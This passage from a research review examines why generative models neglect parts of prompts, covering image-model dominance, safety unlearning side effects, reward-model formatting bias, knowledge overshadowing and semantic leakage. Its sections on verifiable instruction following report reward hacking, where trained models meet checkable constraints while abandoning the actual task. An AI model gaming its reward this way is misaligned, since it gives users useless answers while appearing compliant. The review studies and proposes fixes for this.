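Leakage could also explain the result, since "Black African" may have influenced everyone in the picture. You could test this by asking for white doctors with Black children, and for Black and white doctors side by side. If only the reversed charity scene failed, the stereotype would be the better explanation. The training data probably contain such a stereotype, since 148 of the 150 patients in images generated from prompts such as "HIV patient receiving care" were Black.

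Spennemann (2025), in *Prompt fidelity of ChatGPT4o / Dall-E3 text-to-image visualisations*, measured a milder version of the problem in 430 pictures of museum curators and of women in creative jobs. ChatGPT wrote detailed prompts, and DALL-E 3, which OpenAI replaced in late March 2025, drew the pictures. Of the 710 attributes specified in the prompts, 15.6% came out wrong.

The pictures of women allow a useful comparison. When the prompt didn't mention age, 91% of the women looked 20 to 30, and when it didn't mention glasses, 90% had none. These defaults are about equally strong. Yet DALL-E 3 left out requested glasses only 4% of the time, and got the requested age wrong in 8 of 16 cases. So the strength of a default doesn't by itself determine whether it overrides the prompt. (ChatGPT estimated the ages from the faces, and phrases like "middle-aged" are vague, so some of the errors may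 be the judge's.)

Alenichev described further Midjourney experiments with a reversed prompt at a panel in February 2026. Sadki (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence, real racism* that a complex prompt eventually produced the scene, but over repeated iterations the doctor became white and the children became Black. Sadki concludes that the system is "incapable of imagining" the reversed scene, which goes too far if one prompt succeeded. His account gives no model version or counts, so it doesn't show whether newer versions fail less often.

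Newer systems still have defaults of this kind. BMJ Group's *Images do not align with medical workforce statistics* describes a December 2025 test in which ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 produced 24 portraits of doctors in various specialties. Only six were women, all in obstetrics and gynaecology or paediatrics. The prompts didn't specify gender, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have ignored an explicit request for a female surgeon.

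## Can fine-tuning on skewed data create or cure dominance?

Fine-tuning can make one concept crowd others out of a picture, and the effect is stronger when the new training images look nearly alike. Undoing a bad association seems harder. In a small test model, extra examples either left the old mistake in place or erased abilities the model already had.

Fine-tuning can cause three problems that are easy to confuse. Training on a narrow set of images can strengthen one concept at the expense of whatever else the prompt mentions. A skewed reward can strengthen one kind of requirement, such as a word limit, at the expense of the task itself. Specialised training can also weaken skills that it doesn't exercise. This last problem isn't dominance, because a weakened skill fails even when the prompt asks for nothing else.

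### One landmark, five levels of variety

Jeong and Lee suspected that Neuschwanstein dominates because its photographs are so alike, with the same white walls and pointed towers against the same mountains. Coasters, by contrast, vary in shape, colour and material. To test this, they taught Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 new concepts from sets of images with different amounts of variety.

They followed a method called DreamBooth, which attaches a new concept to a word with no clear meaning. "Sks castle" stood for Neuschwanstein, "sks mountain" for Machu Picchu and "sks arena" for the Colosseum. The training prompts left out the landmarks' real names so the models couldn't draw on their existing associations with those names.

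For each landmark, Jeong and Lee built five sets of 120 images from LAION. They grouped the images by the cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings, with thresholds from 0.95 for the most uniform set down to 0.75 for the most varied, in steps of 0.05. Measurements with a second image model, DINOv2, confirmed the overall trend in variety. Jeong and Lee trained only the image network, for 100 passes through each set, and left the text encoder unchanged.

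The test used 50 prompts that paired the new concept with something else, such as "A sks castle with a fountain nearby", and 50 more with the order reversed ("A fountain next to a sks castle"). Order matters because the first-named object has an advantage in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ten random seeds per prompt, each fine-tuned model produced 1,000 images.

The DvD scores tended to rise as the training images became more alike. On version 1.4, the mountain's score was 29.93 points higher with the most uniform set than with the most varied one, but on version 2.1 the difference was only 7.29 points. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a strong trend, gave a p-value of 0.0005 in both cases. The trend was statistically significant for five of the six combinations of landmark and version, all except the arena on version 2.1, where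 the scores hardly varied.

The same pattern appeared when Jeong and Lee taught the models a character (the Minions) and a style (Van Gogh's), and when a different vision-language model judged the landmark images. They also checked whether ordinary words like "castle" could explain the result. Before fine-tuning, only 0% to 18% of the prompts scored above the threshold of 36, depending on the word and the version. All five sets for a landmark also used the same word, so the word can't explain the differences between them.

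This is the best evidence that similar training images can cause a concept to crowd out others, because Jeong and Lee changed the images themselves and kept the number of images, the length of training and the test prompts the same. However, they don't report how well the fine-tuned models draw a fountain alone. A hundred passes through 120 near-identical castle images might damage a model's ability to draw fountains at all, which would also raise the score. The check on the original models can't rule this out, since any such damage would come from the fine-tuning. Prompting each fine-tuned model with "a fountain" would show whether it can still draw one.

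The uniform and varied sets may also differ in how much they show besides the castle. The castle might fill the frame in every photograph of the uniform set, while the varied set is more likely to include people, trees and other buildings. A model trained on the uniform set could learn to leave no room for a fountain in a picture of "sks castle". You could test this with two more sets, one showing the castle from a single viewpoint with many different objects beside it, and the other showing it from many viewpoints with nothing beside it.

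It is also unclear how far the result explains dominance in the original models. Jeong and Lee compared LAION images for the names and objects they used to collect DominanceBench. The median cosine distance between images in a category, which is lower when they are more alike, was 0.308 for landmarks, 0.442 for characters, 0.466 for artists and 0.467 for everyday objects. Landmarks fit the hypothesis well, but images associated with an artist are hardly more alike than images of objects, even though the benchmark also treats artists' names as dominant. Either something else, such as fame, makes those names dominant, or CLIP's distances don't capture what paintings in one style have in common. Both Stable Diffusion versions date from 2022, and the effect on the mountain was much smaller in the later one, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

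### Can more training break a bad association?

The coloured shapes of Okawa and colleagues provide a simple test of repair. The model from the previous section that drew small triangles instead of small circles had trained on only four combinations:

- large red circles
- large red triangles
- large blue circles
- small blue triangles

Okawa and colleagues then fine-tuned it with one missing combination at a time.

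In one run they added large blue triangles, but the model still drew small triangles in place of small circles, even with a learning rate as high as in the original training. The added examples should in principle have helped, because large and small blue triangles differ only in size, so comparing them shows what "small" means. In two other runs they added the small circles themselves, red in one and blue in the other. These examples overwrote what the model had learned before, including the correct colour and shape for large blue triangles.

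The first failure probably happens because the model can fit pictures of large triangles without changing what it draws for "small", so training on them produces no error that would break the link between "small" and "triangle". Pictures of small circles do produce that error. But fine-tuning adjusts parameters the model also uses for everything else, and the new examples alone don't stop the model from changing too much.

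Repair may still be possible. In experiments by Sethi and colleagues, models trained from scratch on many combinations of shape and colour learned to draw combinations missing from their training data. A mixture of small circles and all the old examples might therefore work better than either kind alone. Malakouti and Kovashka fine-tuned a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, to draw "mouse chasing cat", with only partial success.

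A more direct test would take the model Jeong and Lee trained on their most uniform castle set, train it further on their most varied set, and count how often the fountain reappears.

### Removing one concept can damage the rest

Developers also fine-tune image models to stop them from producing certain things, especially nudity. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using harmless prompts from GenEval. It leaves out the position and colour-attribution categories because the original model did so badly on them. The table shows some of the results as percentages, and the last column gives the loss relative to the original model's average.

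| Method | One object | Colour | Count | Two objects | Average | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.1 | 73.4 | 36.9 | 34.9 | 60.8 | – |
| DES | 96.6 | 68.9 | 31.3 | 30.1 | 56.7 | 6.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 96.3 | 72.9 | 27.2 | 20.5 | 54.2 | 10.9 |
| STEREO | 88.4 | 60.4 | 20.9 | 17.2 | 46.7 | 23.2 |
| MACE | 80.6 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 8.8 | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| SLD | 97.5 | 70.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 | 58.4 | 3.9 |
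| SAGE | 97.2 | 73.4 | 34.4 | 34.4 | 59.8 | 1.6 |

SLD steers each image during generation without retraining the model. It did little harm, but it only reduced the success rate of attempts to get unsafe images from 67.6% with the original model to 59.8%. SAGE is Yousaf and colleagues' own method.

Some of the damage is specific to combining objects. AdvUnlearn lowered the score for one object by less than two points. If that loss applied independently to each object in a pair, the two-object score would fall from 34.9% to about 33.6%, but it fell to 20.5%. With MACE, the same calculation gives about 23.6%, and the actual score is 8.8%. So a model can keep nearly all of its ability to draw single objects and still get much worse at drawing two together. But this could be a general loss of skill at combining things, with no concept gaining at another's expense.

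Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the text encoder, which several of these methods retrain. The training moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards safe ones, and harmless prompts move as well. To measure this, they compute the spread of the embeddings z of B harmless prompts around their mean z̄:

spread = (1/B) Σ ‖zᵢ − z̄‖²

DES reduced the spread to about 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 71%. Many prompts' nearest neighbours also changed, so "three golden retrievers" might end up closer to an unrelated prompt about a cat. Scores on TIFA, a test that asks separate questions about the objects, counts and other details in an image, fell from 76.3 to 71.6 with DES and to 63.1 with AdvUnlearn. CLIP's overall similarity score fell only from 26.5 to 25.5 with DES, which helps explain why earlier evaluations missed the problem.

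SAGE tests this explanation. It adds two terms to DES's training, one that penalises a loss of spread and one that preserves the similarities between neighbouring prompts. The spread term alone raised DES's TIFA score from 71.6 to 74.5, and the neighbour term alone raised it to 76.0, almost the original level. With both, the score was 75.4, and only 1.2% of the attacks succeeded. These results are much better evidence than a correlation between spread and quality. The fix was less complete on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SAGE lowered the TIFA score from 79.1 to 75.7 and 12.2% of attacks still succeeded.

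### Rewards for bold text and lists

Language models usually learn to answer helpfully partly from preference data, in which people or another model choose the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the choices favour an irrelevant feature, the language model can learn to produce it.

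In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested for formatting bias with pairs of answers that were identical except for one kind of formatting. A judge that ignored formatting would prefer each version 50% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 75.75% of the time.

Longer answers also tend to win. In a dataset of human votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. When GPT-4 judged answers for AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of general helpfulness, the averages were 325 and 239. These figures alone don't prove a bias, since longer answers may contain more useful information. But extra information can't explain a preference for bold text when the answers are otherwise identical.

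Zhang and colleagues then created the bias deliberately. They removed every example with the target format from a preference dataset, added a few pairs in which the formatted answer was preferred, and trained a reward model on the modified dataset.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for bold | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
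| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest shift in the table took at most about 500 pairs. The slight preference for bold in the first row presumably came from the language model they built the reward model on, because the data no longer contained any bold text. When they added equal amounts of both formats, the preference for bold tended to dominate the preference for lists, so they doubled the share of list examples. With 0.7% bold and 1.4% lists, the preference was 83% for bold and 80% for lists.

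The bias also spread to the language model's answers. Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write five answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Llama to favour the best. Llama already used a lot of bold text and lists, and it used more of both after this training, even when the reward model had not been trained on any of the added pairs.

This training strengthens a default, but the results don't show that the default overrides a request, because none of the test prompts asked for plain paragraphs. A model can have a strong default and still drop it when asked, as the glasses in DALL-E 3's portraits showed. You could test this by asking the same language model for an answer without lists before and after the training.

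Deleting the biased examples isn't a very good cure. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the injection experiment with 0.7% bold and 1.4% lists. Filtering reduced the bias only partly and made the reward model considerably less accurate in general. Two methods that targeted the bias during training brought the preferences for bold and lists close to 50%. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) instead adds examples in which the biased answer loses, which is roughly the injection experiment in reverse. It takes pairs in which neither answer shows the bias and rewrites the losing answer to include lists, jargon or vague language.

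### When the constraint beats the task

A program can check some requirements without a judge, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and its checks aren't biased toward bold text. Training with such a program creates a different skew, because the program checks whether an answer meets a constraint (one checkable requirement on the output) but not whether the answer does the task.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied this kind of training. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, a program scores them by the constraints they meet, and the training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The researchers trained on 29 new kinds of constraint and the 25 from an older benchmark, IFEval. They then tested the models on their own benchmark, IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 other kinds of constraint, such as keeping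 a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. People checked that each task was compatible with its constraints. (Training for instructions that do conflict comes up in a later section.)

The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open language model.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
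| Constraint reward plus a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 | – |

The training carried over to new constraints, raising the IFBench score by 19 points. But the answers became less helpful. One prompt asked for at least 972 words, including certain keywords, on how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The model repeated the keywords over and over in bold and didn't attempt the calculation. Its maths performance barely changed, so the model hadn't broadly lost ability.

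Part of the fall on AlpacaEval could come from a change of style, because its judge favors long answers. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each answer did the task, regardless of whether it met the constraint. The original model still scored higher. GPT-4.1 may also favor long answers, but a change of style can't explain the flower-shop answer.

To fix this, they consulted a reward model whenever an answer passed at least one constraint. The answer gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, and otherwise lost 0.5. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to under 5. The reward model may also bring back some of the biases described above.

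Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, repeated the constraint-only training on five model settings with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On IFBench, the share of answers that met all their constraints rose on average from 27.0% to 44.9%, but their quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10 on the task alone, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. One task asked for definitions of four musical forms, as a list with "!?!?" for bullets. The trained model listed the four names with the right bullets but didn't define any of them.

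Strict constraints unavoidably cause some loss of quality, but quality also fell by 1.26 points when the answers met the constraints both before and after training. In one such case, the prompt asked the model to explain some code without using any word more than five times. The original model gave a decent explanation within the limit, but after training its whole answer was "config".

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. For a task x, a constraint c and an answer y,

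p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The first factor on the right is high if the answer meets the constraint, and the second is high if the answer is a likely one for the task. The program's reward covers only the first factor, so training can make the answer useless without lowering the reward.

Simply rewarding the second factor doesn't work. When the 1.7-billion-parameter model got a bonus for likely answers, it learned to repeat itself, since repetition is very predictable. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

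Their method, CALIF, sets limits on the bonus. Before training, the model writes one answer to the full prompt and one to the task alone. The software computes how likely each is as an answer to the task, averaged over its tokens, and the two results normally become the lower and upper limits. During training:

- below the lower limit, an answer gets the usual constraint reward
- between the limits, it gets an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint
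- above the upper limit, it gets nothing

With CALIF, 34.6% of answers met all their constraints and the average quality was 4.59, slightly better than before training. So training on constraints doesn't have to make answers worse at the task, although the gain in constraints met was less than half as large as with constraint-only training. CALIF also beat the original models on 40 of 45 comparisons from three other instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 14 for constraint-only training. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model is a more standard safeguard, but in the 1.7-billion-parameter model it preserved quality only when it blocked nearly all of the improvement in meeting constraints.

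The same pattern shows up in released models. In all three pairs of OLMo 3 checkpoints that Yoon and colleagues compared, the version trained with reinforcement learning met more constraints and gave worse answers. That training included other tasks, so the constraint reward may not be the only cause.

They also tested recent frontier models with and without the constraints, using three strong models as judges. Every tested model answered well when given only the task. Adding a constraint lowered the quality of the answers, and the models that met the most constraints lost the most. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote an explanation that scored 9.33 without a constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its entire answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.

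This comparison shows that the model could do the task before the constraint was added, which is the half of the dominance test that most image studies lack. The other half would be to check that the model meets the constraint about as often with a harder task as with a trivial one.

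## Do language models also ignore the less familiar condition?

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when the prompt asked for a famous singer in North Korea. Kim is famous there, but as a politician. This is another case of overshadowing, in which the model ignored the condition "singer".

Models from 2026 still make this kind of mistake, at least when they answer without reasoning first. There is good evidence that common facts overshadow rare ones, but much weaker evidence that this happens more in larger models.

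### How true sentences produce a false answer

In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues say that condition A overshadows condition B if

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

where y is the model's continuation of the prompt. Here A is "in North Korea" and B is "singer". Adding "singer" hardly changes the probabilities, so the model gives the answer it would have given to a request for anyone famous in North Korea.

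This can happen even if every training sentence is true. Suppose the training text contains "Happy New Year" a hundred times and "Happy Groundhog Day" once. A model that has learned to write "Year" after "Happy" and any other word will nearly always be right, but it will also write "Happy Groundhog Year". The result is fluent because "Year" is the normal ending for most of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such imbalances in OLMo's training text, Dolma. When they asked OLMo who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Einstein. They counted 11,365 mentions for the affirmative version and 7,265 for the negated one, so the imbalance doesn't have to be large for the model to overlook the negation. For AI scientists, they counted 431 mentions of men and none of women. That count probably missed some, since OLMo's list of female AI scientists included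 Fei-Fei Li. But if women are that rare in the text, OLMo may have named men partly because it had few women to name.

### The law of overshadowing

To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues use pairs of statements that share most of their words. The common kind appears m times in the training data and the rare kind n times. They define:

- RR = how often the model gives the common answer to the common prompt, where it is right
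- HR = how often the model gives the common answer to the rare prompt, where it is wrong
- Relative hallucination rate: R = HR / RR
- Relative popularity: P = m / n
- Relative length: L = (length of the shared words + length of the distinguishing words) / length of the distinguishing words

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. If a model gave the common answer to 80% of the common prompts and 60% of the rare ones, R would be 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

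Dividing by RR adjusts for a model that hasn't learned the common fact properly, but R has no similar adjustment for the rare fact. A model that had never learned of any North Korean singer could therefore also score high, much as a model that can't draw coasters gets a high DvD score.

The law says that R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of popularity, length and model size S:

- R(P) = α log(P / Pc)
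- R(L) = β log(L / Lc)
- R(S) = γ log(S / Sc)

The constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and Pc, Lc and Sc are the points where the predicted rate is zero. Going from a ratio of 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much to R as going from 10:1 to 100:1. The formulas put no upper limit on R, so they can only hold over a limited range.

Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models trained on sequences of random tokens, so the models had no knowledge from ordinary text. They varied popularity from 2:1 to 100:1 and, separately, length from 1:1 to 100:1, and R followed the predicted lines.

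They then fine-tuned models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on invented facts in ordinary English, on topics such as time, place, gender and negation. In one example, the usual answer to "Where did this event happen?" was New York City, but a rarer event had taken place in Barcelona. The formulas from the random tokens predicted the new rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, which is like predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%.

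The result is impressive, but the researchers set the ratios themselves. In real text, people can express a fact in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues say that measuring its popularity precisely is still an open problem, so we can't yet use the law to predict which North Korean singers a model will overlook.

One attempt to test the effect of prompt length used a single example on GPT-4o. In a short prompt about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box, GPT-4o correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When the prompt also listed the rest of the apparatus, GPT-4o answered 50%. But the longer prompt also looks more like the famous thought experiment, so familiarity could explain the change just as well as length.

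Their theoretical explanation is that the model over-generalises the common pattern. They derive an upper limit on its error for the common statements, which falls as those statements become more numerous or the shared text becomes longer. That explains why the model learns the common pattern well. It doesn't predict how often the pattern will spill over to the rare statements, or why the rate should follow a logarithm. (The law is also about how frequent a fact is, whereas Jeong and Lee's explanation for image models is about how alike the images are.)

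### What happens over the course of training

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025), Huang, Yan and colleagues trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random-token statements and measured the rate of overshadowing after every pass through the training data. In many runs the rate rose to nearly 100%, stayed there for a while and then fell to zero.

They explain this by how much of the error comes from the rare statements. At first the model gets nearly everything wrong, and most of the error comes from the common statements because there are more of them, so training mainly reduces that part. Once the model has learned the common statements, the rare ones make up much of the remaining error, and the model starts to learn them too.

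Larger models became overshadowed sooner and also recovered sooner, so a larger model could look worse than a smaller one early in training and better later. Because the law has no term for the length of training, its formula for size may describe only one stage of training.

Higher popularity ratios had the same effect, but that result is harder to interpret because Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer rare statements to learn. With more data overall, recovery was slower. The test prompts also came from the training set, so recovery shows that the model had memorised the exceptions. That is easier with a small dataset repeated many times than with the trillions of tokens used to train a large model.

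To see where the distinguishing word gets lost, they looked for a circuit, the small set of connections that matter most for a task. They ran each model on a common and a rare prompt and scored each connection roughly as

score = (change in activity between the two prompts) × (effect of that activity on the preference for the right answer)

They then removed the connections with low scores and examined the attention heads that remained. The prompts had five tokens, so a head that spread its attention evenly would give each one 0.2. Heads that gave the distinguishing word more than 0.2 appeared in the circuit when overshadowing declined, and some of them disappeared when it got worse. In one example, a head in layer 5 passed information about the word to the next part of the network, where the right answer overtook the common one.

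In a model with 410 million parameters, keeping only the best circuit produced the right answer to some prompts that the full model got wrong. This evidence is limited because a search procedure chose how many connections to keep by how well the circuit favoured the right answer, and Huang and colleagues give no success rate for a larger set of prompts. Still, the correlation with attention fits the definition well, since a word that gets little attention can't do much to change the answer.

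### Do larger models overshadow more?

The claim about size is doubtful even in the original experiments. The table shows R, as a percentage, from the 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, which also used random tokens. The ratios are between common and rare statements.

| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 46.6 | 74.2 | 92.6 | 95.8 |
| Pythia 410M | 57.4 | 76.3 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
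| Pythia 1B | 38.9 | 80.3 | 94.7 | 99.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 66.3 | 71.1 | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 63.4 | 85.1 | 87.0 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.5 | 86.2 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

R rises with the ratio in every row. Within the Pythia family, it hardly rises with size. Averaged over the four ratios, R is between 77% and 79% for the first four models and 82% for the largest. At 100:1, R is higher for the smallest Pythia than for the largest. Llama 2 has higher values of R, but it differs from Pythia in more than size.

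*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a later study that measures related things in much larger models, cites an earlier finding by Kandpal and colleagues that accuracy on rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency for larger models to recall common facts instead of rare ones.

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results. The researchers asked each of nine instruction-tuned models, from 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 3,000 short factual questions. In the Llama family, accuracy rose from 14.8% for the smallest model to 44.7% for the largest. But the share of errors where the first token of the right answer had a probability of at least 20% also rose, from 16% to 47%.

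This suggests that large models often encode the correct answer but give another one, although in about four-fifths of these errors the first token was correct. If the answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" doesn't show that the model was likely to name the economist. The clearer cases, in which the model chose a different first token, rose from 84 to 170 of the 3,000 questions, while total errors fell from 2,559 to 1,659.

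When the models chose a wrong first token in this way, larger instruction-tuned models gave it a higher probability. In models without instruction tuning, that probability stayed at about 30% regardless of size. So instruction tuning may matter more than size here. These results don't test overshadowing directly, because the questions weren't designed to pair a common condition with a rare one.

Two other studies show that popularity still affects models' answers. In an example from *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois in a multiple-choice question whose answer was the less famous Marie de' Medici. Accuracy changed a lot when the researchers varied the popularity of the wrong options and kept the questions the same. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether models can recall someone whose name the prompt leaves out. Popular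 names had a more consistent advantage in frontier models than in models with 8 billion parameters. However, recalling popular names better is different from ignoring a condition that the prompt states.

The closest test of current models is *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), for which Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues collected 30 well-known riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. A model that ignores the change will still answer that Friday is the horse.

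Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered versions. About 91% of their errors on the altered versions came from looking for a trick. People solved 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions, so the altered ones weren't especially hard. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version.

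These models can surely add three days to Friday, so inability doesn't explain the drops well. Model size doesn't either, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drops and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest. The models also had to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, without extended reasoning. In *ShadowBench*, reasoning models did better because they could first write out the hidden name. Reasoning might help with the riddles too, by letting a model work out that Monday comes three days after Friday.

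### Bringing the ignored word back with CoDA

Zhang and colleagues also propose a correction, CoDA, that needs no further training. It first removes words from the prompt and compares the model's probabilities with and without them. For each plausible next token y, it computes

log [p(y | full prompt) / p(y | prompt without the word)]

A token with a negative value is more likely when the word is absent. CoDA sums the negative values and adds a bonus for tokens that are plausible only when the word is present. It uses the total to detect whether the prompt contains an overshadowed word.

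CoDA then chooses the next token by the same log ratio instead of by probability. In an invented example, "Kim" has a probability of 0.50 with the word "singer" in the prompt and 0.60 without it, while a real singer's name has 0.10 and 0.02. The ordinary method picks "Kim", but CoDA picks the singer's name because its log ratio is about 1.61, compared with about −0.18 for "Kim". A strange token could also have a high ratio, so CoDA only considers tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability.

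Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on two models with 7 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers. In the first test, the model must give an altered ending to a proverb, and in the second, it is given information that contradicts what it learned in training.

| Test | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered proverbs (MemoTrap) | 28.8 | 41.9 | 31.3 | 42.5 |
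| Contradicting information (NQ-Swap) | 8.5 | 26.8 | 12.6 | 27.7 |
| Times of invented events | 41.4 | 65.0 | 39.5 | 61.2 |
| Random-token statements | 20.8 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 49.5 |

CoDA beat the other methods in all these tests. Asking the models to reason step by step improved accuracy on the first two but slightly lowered it on the times of events. CoDA's gains show that the right answer was often among the plausible tokens but ranked below a more familiar one. CoDA still left more than half of the answers wrong in three of the four tests, and both models are several generations old.

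Deleting a word can also make a complicated question meaningless. *ActiShade* (2026), which deals with questions that take several steps to answer, adds random noise to parts of the question instead of deleting them.

### When an irrelevant word has too much influence

Leakage is nearly the opposite of overshadowing, because a word that should make no difference changes the answer. If A is "Michael's favorite food is" and B is "Henry likes koalas", then p(y | A, B) should be close to p(y | A). Leakage makes the two differ, so the model might say that Michael's favorite food is eucalyptus leaves.

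Gonen, Blevins and colleagues first measured leakage in language models in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* They wrote 109 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair includes an irrelevant concept ("He likes koalas. His favorite food is") and the other leaves it out. The Leak-Rate is the percentage of pairs in which the model's answer is closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt includes it, with ties counting as half. Without leakage, the Leak-Rate should be about 50%.

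GPT-3.5 scored 74.3%, GPT-4 scored 70.8% and GPT-4o scored 76.9% on one automatic measure of similarity. The table shows the other ten models' scores on the same measure.

| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8 | 72.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.4 | 71.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 71.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6 | 76.3 |

A Leak-Rate of 76% could mean that only 52% of the answers showed leakage, if the other 48% split evenly by chance (52% + 24% = 76%). Gonen and colleagues also chose concepts with strong associations, so ordinary prompts probably leak less. They suggest that instruction tuning increases leakage because it rewards answers that seem specific and informative.

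Some of these answers could be exaggerations of a reasonable guess about one person, since someone who likes yellow may be a little more likely to enjoy driving a yellow bus. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation in *Guilt by Association* by giving the trait to someone other than the person in the question. They used 246 prompts in three versions. For example, "he" likes koalas and the question is about his food, or Henry likes koalas and the question is about either Henry's food or Michael's.

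All nine models still had Leak-Rates above 50% when the names didn't match, and four of them leaked more than when the names matched. So leakage doesn't depend on the model linking the trait to the person in the question. (The prompts were only two sentences long, though, and a reader might also wonder why they mention Henry at all.)

Chen and colleagues then looked for the same effect in guesses about gender. In one condition, someone shopped at a cosmetics store, and in the other, someone only walked past it. When concepts associated with women appeared in the scene without involving the person, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% for neutral scenes such as walking down the street. Across concepts associated with either gender, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as when the person was directly involved with the concept. The newest of the nine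 models was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the others had at most 8 billion parameters.

A model can have low leakage without reading the prompt carefully. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) used the same kind of measure on four Qwen2.5 models and found that the smallest leaked least, at 69% on the original prompts. It leaked less because it ignored the colour in the prompt, often writing the same continuation whatever the colour was. That would be a failure if the colour mattered. The model with 3 billion parameters scored high, at 83%, mainly because it kept repeating words from the prompt. The rate fell to 75% for the model with 7 billion.

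The effect of model size also depends on what the irrelevant text says. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different text placed before factual questions raised the score of a wrong answer. Larger models were better at resisting false statements but more likely to repeat random words. With a false statement, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the increase fell from 9.69 in a model with 111 million parameters to 2.30 in one with 13 billion. With a random word, such as "Calculator", it rose from 0.82 to 1.97.

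Leakage also persists in newer and larger models. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in the stories. But when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Other models then read two stories and had to match a secret word to one of them. They chose correctly 78% of the time for stories by Opus 4.6 and 79% for stories by Llama 4, compared with 50% for guessing. For Opus, the result was the same without any instruction to keep the word secret.

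In this experiment, leakage made the models break only part of an instruction. They avoided the word but still hinted at it. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, in which outputs avoided a forbidden word but were closer to its meaning than outputs from prompts that never mentioned it.

Stronger instructions reversed the secret word's influence. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid every theme associated with the secret, most of them wrote stories unusually far from those themes. When the secret was "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. Readers picked the wrong story more often than they would have by chance, so the secret word was still affecting what the models wrote.

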